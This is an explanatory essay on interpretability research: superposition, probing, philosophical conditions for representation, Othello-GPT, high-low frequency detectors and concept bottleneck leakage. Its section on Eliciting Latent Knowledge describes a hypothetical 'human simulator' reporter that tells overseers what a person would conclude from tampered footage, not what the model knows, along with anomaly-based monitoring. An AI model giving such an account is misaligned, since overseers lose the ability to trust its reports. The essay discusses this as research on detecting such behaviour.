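# Named and unnamed concepts in neural networks: what it means for a model to represent something nobody has labelled

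## What are units, concepts and labels in a neural network?

Artificial neural networks turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Some of those numbers track things people have words for, like the colour of a bird's wing or the language of a text. Sometimes a network's builders choose the thing in advance and train a particular number to match it, but more often nobody chooses, and researchers work out afterwards what the numbers track. Some of the things they find have familiar names, and others have no label in any dataset. The numbers may also track structure that no person has noticed. Sorting these cases requires a few terms and an account of what it means for a number inside a program to represent something.

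### Activations and units

A network that identifies birds from photographs receives each photograph as a list of pixel values. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds constants and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network repeats these steps with new weights, layer after layer, until the last list holds one score per species. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual names for these parts. Each output of a weighted sum is a neuron, its value for a given input is its activation, and the full list of activations is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

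Training sets the weights automatically. It scores the network's outputs with a training objective (for the bird classifier, how much probability goes to the right species; for a language model, how much goes to the word that actually comes next) and adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, to improve the score. The activations in the middle of the network take whatever form improves the score. A builder who wants one neuron to respond to red wings can add a penalty for every photograph on which that neuron's activation doesn't match the human annotations, and the result is a named unit. A unit that forms without such a penalty is a discovered unit. Standard training has no such penalty, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that the ordinary objective rewards prediction and contains nothing that would make the activations separate into meaningful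 parts.

A unit is one number that a network computes and uses. The simplest example is a neuron's activation, but a unit can also be the strength of a direction in activation space. A direction gives each neuron a fixed weight, say 0.8 for one and -0.6 for another, and its strength on a given photograph is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that which kind of unit makes sense depends on the place in the network. Where a function like the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, it singles out individual neurons. In the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output, nothing singles out one neuron over a mixture of several, so a concept may lie along any direction.

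The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. Its strong form is that activations are roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how much of that concept the input contains. Researchers have found many directions that shift a model's behaviour when added to its activations, but also a fair number of concepts that curve through several dimensions and fit no single direction. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, which seems about right.

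### Why one neuron often responds to several things

Most neurons don't have just one meaning, which makes researchers' work harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a polysemantic neuron, one that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Brains have the same complication. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

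The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input whose value the activations encode. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension with little loss if both are rare. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and a single number stores the first minus the second. A positive number means the first is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, that happens with probability *p*², and a decoder built from ReLUs recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance. That share is 89% for features present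 one time in ten and 99% for features present one time in a hundred.

Packing features into fewer dimensions creates ambiguity when too many of them are present together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any mixture of at most two colours gets its own point. But equal amounts of all three cancel, so a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) lands on the same point as a dark red (one third red and nothing else), and no decoder can tell them apart. Most features are absent from most inputs, though, so these ambiguous combinations seldom occur.

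How well features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. In the two-feature example, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. For larger layers, Shi and colleagues report that reading back every combination of active features with one linear map requires a layer width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the layer's activations requires a width roughly proportional to that number.

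Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two neurons represent one feature each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and no information has been lost. Small networks trained on artificial data do use superposition, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the idea to a commercial language model, takes those results to show that it definitely happens in at least some situations. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Whichever explanation is right, a single neuron is often the wrong thing to name. Directions are better candidates, and researchers look for them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

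### Entities, concepts, labels and symbols

An entity is anything in the world or the data that a unit may stand for, such as a species, a date format, the red patch on a red-winged blackbird's shoulder or a process like moulting. A concept is a reusable way of grouping cases. Someone who has the concept "red wing" can sort new photographs into those that show one and those that do not. A label is a human annotation marking a concept as present in one particular example.

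A concept can be unlabelled even when people have words for it. For example, if a collection of bird photographs is labelled only with species names, "red wing" is an unlabelled concept in that collection. An unnamed concept is one for which people have no established word or description, so nobody could have written the label.

A symbol is a unit or discrete code that a system uses, across contexts, to stand for an entity. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts symbols with indices. Smoke is an index of fire because fire causes it, whereas the word "fire" is connected to fire only by use or convention. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, accordingly took symbols to be arbitrary in shape and composable into larger expressions. Lorello and Lippi, in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations*, add that both properties require a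 discrete set of symbols, and that most systems that reason or plan receive theirs ready-made, as when a programmer gives a chess program its code for "knight".

Other systems have to form their symbols from raw perception. One of Lorello and Lippi's examples is Latplan, which learns from pairs of images showing a scene before and after an action. It produces a set of true-or-false variables and a description of the actions in terms of them, which an ordinary planning program can then use. Learned symbols can have faults that a programmer's code for "knight" normally does not. Two entities may share one code, which makes the code ambiguous, as happens with a polysemantic neuron. One entity may also have several codes, which makes the coding impure.

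There are also degrees of human help between "supplied" and "learned" concepts. People may label every concept in every example, only the answer to the final task, only relations between examples (such as that two pictures show the same digit), or nothing.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

Given labels, the standard way to look for a concept inside a trained network is a probe. The researcher runs many photographs through the bird classifier, records the activations at some layer, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the label "red wing" from those activations alone. If it predicts well on photographs held back from its training, the activations carry information about red wings. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this exact. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

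I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, minus the uncertainty left afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below that remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. A high loss guarantees nothing. A linear probe on the two-feature code above would score poorly on features that a ReLU decoder reads almost perfectly.

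A good probe also doesn't establish that the network uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count black shapes in simple images. The network splits each image into patches and uses a separate summary token to produce its answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the object patches, but swapping the activations changed the answer. The experiment used one small network and artificial images, so it is weak evidence of how often probing and swapping give different results.

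Language models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and split it into sparse-autoencoder directions. Of the 100 directions most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 directions from the overlap flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The directions that ranked highly only for the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but most of the probe's weight lay on directions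 that affected the model's answers much less than they affected the probe's output.

### What it takes to represent something

Machine-learning researchers commonly call any internal state of a network a "representation" of its input. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that smoke indicates fire without representing it in any meaningful way. Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more, and Harding condenses their requirements into three conditions: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

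"Use" has to mean using the information itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. A person uses the map's information when navigating with it, but not when mopping up milk with it. Harding's test is to alter the activations so that they carry less information about the property, as measured by every plausible probe, while keeping everything else the same, and then to see whether performance drops. Keeping everything else the same is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties at once.

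Suppose a researcher looks at the ten photographs that most strongly activate one unit of the bird classifier, sees ten red-winged blackbirds, and calls it the "red wing" unit. Each of the conditions for applying that label can fail.

- **Information.** The unit really tracks marsh reeds. In the original collection nearly every red-winged blackbird sits among reeds, so the unit does predict red wings there. In a new collection with red wings equally common in front of every background, it is just as active without a red wing as with one.
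- **Use.** The unit tracks red wings faithfully against any background, but the later layers give it no weight and identify the species from the shape of the bill. A probe would succeed. Setting the unit to zero would change no species score.
- **Error.** A red leaf lies across the wing of a plain black bird, the unit fires, and the classifier outputs "red-winged blackbird". If the unit stands for red wings, it is wrong about this photograph, and its error explains the wrong answer. But someone could reply that it stands for "red wing, or red leaf on a wing", and then it made no mistake. Anyone willing to keep patching the description in this way will never find an error, and "the unit represents X" will come to mean only that the unit fires when it fires.

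Baker and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a brain region that responds to faces and to face-like objects such as electrical outlets. If correlation alone determines what the region represents, it represents "face or outlet" and is always right. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its job is to help find other people. The standard of correctness has to come from something other than when the unit fires. Human labels supply that standard for a named unit, but a discovered unit has no labels, so the standard must come from the unit's function in the network, which is usually much less clear.

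Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any one definition would suit every field, or even every co-author of their paper. The three conditions are still a good minimum for claims about what a model has learned. A unit that fails the first condition has the wrong name, while one that fails the second may be named correctly without explaining any of the model's behaviour.

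### The variable and its description

In the case of the red leaf, the unit stayed the same while its description changed. Guide Labs keeps the two separate by defining a concept as a pair. The first part is a variable in the model (an activation, embedding or dimension) that helps produce the output and that an engineer can modify to change the model's behaviour. The second part is what a person sees, which consists of a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words.

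A variable can have a predictable effect on the output even when its description is inaccurate or incomplete, and the reverse is also possible. In an example from Guide Labs, a variable described as "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Someone who turns the variable up or down can correctly predict the effect on the output, even though the description is incomplete.

Guide Labs defines a concept as something humans can recognise, so a variable that no one can describe does not count as one, however much the model depends on it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, and state that it need not have a natural human description. Anyone who wants to ask about unnamed concepts needs the broader definition, because the narrower one excludes them. Pairing each unit with a description is still useful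 for keeping track of units, as long as the description can be left blank. A named unit gets its description in advance, through training against labels, while a discovered unit starts without one, and whoever adds it later may get it wrong.

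## In what senses can a concept lack a label?

How hard it is to describe a discovered unit depends on what is missing. In the mildest case, only an entry in the dataset is missing. For example, Othello is a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A file that records games as lists of moves ("A4" and so on) does not record which discs are black at any point. "Black disc on A4" is therefore unlabelled in that file, although every player has a name for it and a short program could replay the games and add the label.

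People can also know a concept well without knowing that it matters for their question. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who want to know which headlines attract clicks. The researchers know what surprise is, but they don't know beforehand that it predicts clicks, so they have no particular reason to label headlines for it.

Other concepts can be described in a sentence but have no word. Someone could read the description "fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other" once and then label photographs for it, but English had no ordinary word for this concept when researchers found neurons that respond to it.

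Some concepts may be teachable only through examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, taught strategies from the chess program AlphaZero to four grandmasters by showing them positions and the program's moves. They chose this method partly because an explanation might have required new language. It is hard to be sure that a concept can be taught only this way, because a short description may exist that nobody has found yet.

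Finally, a model may use concepts that no person has grasped. Nobody can explain a current example, because explaining it would require grasping it, so the evidence has to be indirect. For example, Schut and colleagues found that activations from AlphaZero's own games have dimensions that activations from human games lack. An extra dimension might reflect a new concept, but the dimension alone isn't enough to identify the concept or to establish that it is a single one.

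"Black" and "surprise" may therefore be unlabelled, but they are not unnamed. The contrast in detail, the strategies shown by example and the ungrasped concepts all start out both unlabelled and unnamed. Concepts also move between these groups as people learn, as two well-studied cases show.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. Nobody told the model the rules or that there was a board. The researchers then trained probes to read off whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. With non-linear probes (small two-layer networks), the error rate was 26.2% on an untrained model and 1.7% on the trained one, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to represent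 the board in a form that no set of directions could capture.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same model and changed the labels. Instead of black and white they used "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Their best results at any layer were:

| Probe and labels | Squares classified correctly |
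|---|---|
| No probe: always guess the likeliest colour for that square and move | 61.8% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Arithmetic explains the pattern. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *s* be +1 on odd-numbered moves and −1 on even ones. The disc's colour is the product *m* × *s*, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add weighted activations, so it cannot compute this product, but a two-layer probe can. The linear probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so getting those right and guessing the colour of the rest gives roughly 75% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the released model and also concluded that the linear probe's black-and-white score can be explained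 by which squares are occupied. For mine and yours, the linear probe matched the non-linear one, at about 99%.

The model also uses this code. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations, as if a disc had changed owner or disappeared. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predictions had 2.7 errors per position without the edit, 0.10 after edits that changed a disc's owner, and 0.02 after edits that erased a disc. The result doesn't hold for every Othello model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer model makes legal moves about 95% of the time and has a linear code for the board, but doesn't use that code to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer model does.

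The concepts here already had names, since "mine" and "yours" are among the first words children learn. The first researchers labelled the board as a spectator would, by the colour of each disc. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious labels, because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. Nanda and colleagues conclude that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions".

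### A visual feature without a name

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that they had not expected to find. Each neuron fires when one side of its patch of the image has high spatial frequency (brightness changes rapidly, as in fur or mesh) and the other side has low spatial frequency, as in a blurred background. They called these neurons high-low frequency detectors.

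*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) found fifteen of these detectors in one layer and tested the description in several ways. Images optimised from random noise to excite a detector always showed a contrast between fine and coarse patterns, and so did the photographs that excited it most. In artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. The weights show that each detector takes input from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture on one side and one for coarse texture on the other. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help to find boundaries. This makes sense because a sharp subject in a photograph often stands against an out-of-focus background.

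The name was new in 2020, but the units it describes may already have been found. Three months earlier, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) had described "blur-contrast boundary" units in another image network, AlexNet. Entezari and Bair examined all 256 units in its second layer and judged 36 to be mainly of this kind. The 2021 article found its own AlexNet examples in the same layer, so the two names probably refer to the same kind of unit. People who had worked on vision for decades also had related concepts. Photographers call the quality of out-of-focus blur "bokeh", and neuroscientists had studied cells in the cat visual cortex that respond to boundaries between textures.

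Entezari and Bair predicted that similar cells might exist in visual cortex. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later reported something close, although they were not looking for these detectors in particular. They recorded neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to make twenty images per neuron that excited it strongly but differed from one another as much as possible, and then showed these images to the same mice. The images produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image.

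Many of the neurons have a divided field of view. One part responds to a texture even when the texture is shifted, and the other responds only to a fixed pattern. In about 77% of the neurons analysed, the shiftable part preferred higher frequencies. Ding and colleagues note that these neurons closely resemble high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both serve to find boundaries. The match is only partial, because the coarse side of the network's detectors responds to low frequencies in general and not to one particular pattern. They leave it to later work to determine whether primates have such cells.

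### Which groupings are entities?

If any reusable way of grouping cases counts as a concept, there are far too many concepts. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude from optimised images that it detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, not some subtle property they share. Someone could invent a word for "cat face, car front or cat leg" and label a million photographs with it. The neuron would match that label very well, but few people would say it stands for one thing.

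The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before that date is blue.

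Whether a concept seems artificial depends on which concepts one starts from. The definition of grue mentions a date, but so would a definition of green for someone brought up on grue and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise). They would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Othello-GPT provides a similar example. "Mine" seems contrived to someone who starts from colours, because it means black on odd moves and white on even ones, and "black" seems contrived in the same way to someone who starts from ownership. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues ask whether a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects is a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

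Goodman's answer was that some concepts are projectible, meaning that past cases support predictions about new ones. He thought "green" is projectible because it has long been used in successful predictions. New concepts have no such record, which is a problem for anyone looking for them, although Goodman allowed them to inherit some projectibility from related concepts. In practice, researchers can instead check whether a unit's description still holds on new data, as they did when they tested high-low frequency detectors on artificial images. Such tests eliminate many rival descriptions, but no test made before the date in grue's definition can distinguish green from grue.

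In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine linked projectibility to real similarities among things. Richard Boyd later described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Red-winged blackbirds share a shape, a song and a shoulder patch because they share ancestors, so seeing one of these properties is a reason to expect the others. No such mechanism connects whiskers to car bonnets. But many good concepts are not natural kinds. The concept "mine" in the board game Othello depends on rules that people made up, and a change in spatial frequency can come from a camera's focus, a change of material or the text of a watermark.

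Schut and colleagues rely on usefulness instead. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it helps with a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They test a concept by teaching it to another agent and checking whether that agent's performance improves. This handles the cat-and-car neuron fairly well, because its three parts can be taught separately with nothing lost. But usefulness depends on the task and the data. Marsh reeds are a useful sign of red-winged blackbirds in a collection where the two always appear together. Similarly, until Goodman's date, a jeweller who sorts by grue does exactly as well as one who sorts by green.

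None of these answers singles out the entities by itself, but they are more convincing in combination. The case for "mine" is much better than a high score on one dataset would be, because "mine" predicts legal moves, works in games the probe was not trained on, and follows from the symmetry of the rules, which explains why it works.

### How an unnamed unit can be wrong

A discovered unit's errors are harder to identify because there are no labels to check it against. For example, high-low frequency detectors fire where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, although both belong to one object. That response is correct if the detectors represent a change in spatial frequency, but wrong if they represent the edge of an object.

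Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan define error in terms of function. Roughly, a state is supposed to indicate whatever evolution or learning selected it to indicate, and it is in error when it occurs without that thing. The detectors mainly support boundary detection, which suggests that they are in error when they respond to the MP3 player. However, they also feed neurons for textures, curves and bumps, and for some of those a change in frequency may be all that matters. The error could equally lie in the boundary detector, for giving too much weight to accurate evidence. Function therefore rules out some interpretations but sometimes leaves more than one.

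Natural kinds offer another standard. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that "gold" referred to a particular metal long before anyone knew its chemistry, so a person who called pyrite gold was wrong even if nobody at the time could have shown it. By analogy, a unit could represent a kind that nobody has discovered, and be wrong when it fires on things outside that kind. This is probably the best reason to think that error doesn't require a label. But it applies only if such a kind exists and something determines that the unit refers to it rather than to a broader or narrower one.

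Othello allows a cleaner test because the rules determine the true board. When Nanda and colleagues change the model's representation of a square from "yours" to "mine", the model makes moves that would be legal if the square really were "mine", so the false value explains the moves. Errors are harder to identify near the end of a game, when the probes become less accurate and the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the model fails to compute the board or no longer needs to. If it no longer needs to, a wrong value for a square isn't an error, because the model isn't using that value to choose moves.

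### What people and machines each represent

Schut and colleagues use a diagram of two overlapping circles that Been Kim, a co-author, introduced in 2022. *H* is the human representational space, roughly what people know, and *M* is the machine's. The overlap holds what the two spaces share, *H* − *M* holds what only people know, and *M* − *H* holds what only the machine represents. They argue that most interpretability research has tried to force everything in *M* into the overlap, and that *M* − *H* is where people could learn something new. They include new connections between familiar concepts in this region, so the link between surprise and clicks could lie there even though both concepts are familiar.

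The picture is helpful if the circles aren't taken too literally. *H* differs between a grandmaster and a beginner, and it grows. "High-low frequency" moved into the overlap around 2020, when a few researchers described it. Schut and colleagues also treat representations and knowledge as interchangeable, which the mouse study makes doubtful. If human visual cortex contains similar cells, human brains have always represented this contrast without anyone knowing it.

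The broad definition of a concept from Barez and colleagues allows for *M* − *H* because it includes machine-specific concepts, which may have no natural human description. But the definition also requires a concept to be "distinct", and the survey calls a neuron polysemantic when its concepts appear unrelated from a human perspective. Concepts that appear unrelated to people might together form a single machine-specific concept. Researchers would need a standard that doesn't depend on human judgement to tell whether they do. Barez and colleagues describe work on machine-specific concepts as underexplored.

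### Inspecting a model whose concepts are not ours

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes which discs the latest move flipped, but they found this only because they trained a probe for it. Peng and colleagues distinguish probes, which require the researcher to supply a concept as input, from sparse autoencoders, which output candidate concepts for the researcher to examine. A clean result from a set of probes therefore covers only the concepts the researcher chose to test.

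Labels may be inadequate even when the researcher knows exactly what to ask. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that they still show a diamond after it has been stolen. The predictor's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so the owner trains a "reporter", in effect a very capable probe, to read them and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

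People label the training examples, and their labels are reliable only where they can tell what happened. Two different reporters then fit the labels equally well. The direct translator reports what the predictor's activations imply about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They agree on every example that people labelled correctly but differ when the video is misleading, which is when the owner most needs the truth. "The diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are related much as green and grue are.

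Ontology mismatch makes this worse. An ontology here is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world. The predictor might compute with something like the positions of atoms and have no variable for "diamond", which would put the concept in *H* − *M*. With no single unit to read, the translator would have to build the answer out of unfamiliar parts, and that could be harder than imitating a person. The report considers training penalties that favour simple or fast reporters, but for each it describes a possible predictor for which the penalty would still favour the human simulator.

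One reply is that the worst case is unlikely, because any good model of the world would need a concept close to "diamond". Whether that is true depends on how far different learners converge on the same abstractions. The report also requires correct answers only to questions that have clear ones, which leaves out questions such as whether a half-melted diamond still counts as a diamond.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They searched a model's activations for a direction that behaves like truth, in that it gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023, much as Goodman might have, that arbitrary features can also meet this condition, so consistency alone does not identify the model's knowledge.

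Another response, which the Alignment Research Center later pursued, is to look for anomalies instead of attempting a translation. The owner would study how the predictor normally comes to forecast a picture of a diamond, and raise an alarm whenever the predictor reaches the same forecast in a different way. This requires no label for "diamond" and no shared ontology. But a harmless change, such as a new kind of light bulb in the vault, might also set off the alarm, and the owner would still have to find out whether the diamond was gone.

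## How does training tie a unit to a concept people already name?

In a concept bottleneck model, training penalises every unit in one layer for failing to match the label of its assigned concept, and the final prediction depends on that layer alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to convert almost any network into one by resizing a layer to have exactly one unit per concept and training it this way.

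### From photograph to concepts to species

In a bird classifier with a bottleneck, the early layers turn the photograph into one number per concept, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak". The sigmoid function converts each number into a probability between 0 and 1. The last layers use only these concept values to compute a score for each species.

The concept loss measures how far a unit is from its label, usually with the cross-entropy. If *c* is the label (1 for a red wing, 0 for none) and *p* is the unit's value, the loss is

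L = −[c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)].

For a photograph that shows a red wing, *c* is 1 and only the first term counts. The loss is then −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for a unit at 0.9, 0.511 for a unit at 0.6, and 2.303 for a unit at 0.1. The task loss has the same form, −ln of the probability that the model gives to the right species.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses. In independent training, the last layers learn to predict species from the true labels, and they meet the network's own imperfect concept values only after training is over. Sequential training fits the concept units first and then trains the last layers on those units' actual outputs. Joint training adjusts everything at once to reduce

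task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ is a number the builder chooses. With λ near zero, the concept labels hardly matter and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

The 2020 experiments used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The X-ray task was to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

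| Training | Bird species wrong | Typical error in knee grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by a few percentage points. Training on the labels also made the units match the named concepts. The units got roughly 3% of the bird concepts wrong, whereas linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong.

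Concept labels also gave some protection against classifiers relying on the background, such as marsh reeds, to identify a bird. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. Several species share a concept like "red wing", so it appeared against several backgrounds in training, and no single background predicted it well.

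### Where the labels come from

Radiologists supplied the knee labels, which is expensive, but not every medical concept needs a specialist to label it. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which a layperson can spot a fracture, but recognizing an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and recognizing some other concepts requires a radiologist.

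The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had the label "black wing", every crow got it. This removes mistakes, but it turns the label into a fact about the species, so a unit can match the label by detecting the species instead of the wing colour. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of bottleneck on artificial bird images with one attribute swapped for another. Five of the six had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs, but all six detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

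Builders can now also label concepts without human annotators. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual method. A language model generates a list of concepts for the task. An image-text model such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, then scores how well each image fits each concept, and the score serves as the label.

These sources differ in which concepts they can supply. An expert can label any concept she can reliably recognise, even one she can teach only by example, but she has to think of looking for it. A language model can easily suggest concepts that are unlabelled in the data but familiar to people, because people have written about them. It is much less likely to propose an unnamed one. An image-text model can score any phrase, including "fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other", but someone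 must first notice that this contrast matters. The scores are also only as good as the model's knowledge of the subject. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that these methods need concepts that can be put into words and a model with knowledge of the field, which specialised tasks often lack. Bottlenecks built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept lists probably leave out something useful in the images.

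### How a correct unit can carry more than its label

Suppose the "red wing" unit outputs 0.9 for one species and 0.6 for another, and both species have red wings. Rounded to yes or no, both outputs are correct. But the last layers receive the unrounded values, and a cutoff of 0.75 separates the two species. The unit therefore carries information beyond whether the wings are red, which is called leakage.

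Joint training can favour leakage. Moving the unit from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the concept loss by 0.405. With λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds 0.004 to the total loss. If the gap between the species helps the last layers raise the right species' probability from 50% to 51%, the task loss falls by 0.020, about five times that increase. With λ = 1, the probability would have to rise from 50% to more than 75% to offset the extra concept loss.

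Leakage can occur even if the concept units are not trained on the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Every true label was therefore "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a second network to classify the digits as odd or even from the outputs of those two units alone. It was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

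This is possible because a unit's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so two images that are both clearly not a 4 can still get different values. Here the values of the "is a 4" unit roughly followed the direction along which the digit images vary most (the correlation was −0.72). That direction was unlabelled and has no everyday name, but it alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

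Leakage gets worse when the concept list omits something the task requires. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but only two had labelled units. Those two labels settle the answer only when they agree, which is half the time. A network given the two true labels scored 0.875 on a measure of how well it ranked "yes" cases above "no" cases, where 1 is perfect. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units scored 0.999, so the units must have carried information about the third quantity.

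Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the extra information that a unit has about the final answer, compared with the true label:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here *ĉ* is the unit's value, *c* is the label and *y* is the species. If the two red-winged species are the only ones and are equally common, the uncertainty about the species is one bit. Knowing the label removes none of that uncertainty, while knowing the unit's value removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible score. A companion score measures how much information the units carry about one another beyond the true correlations between concepts.

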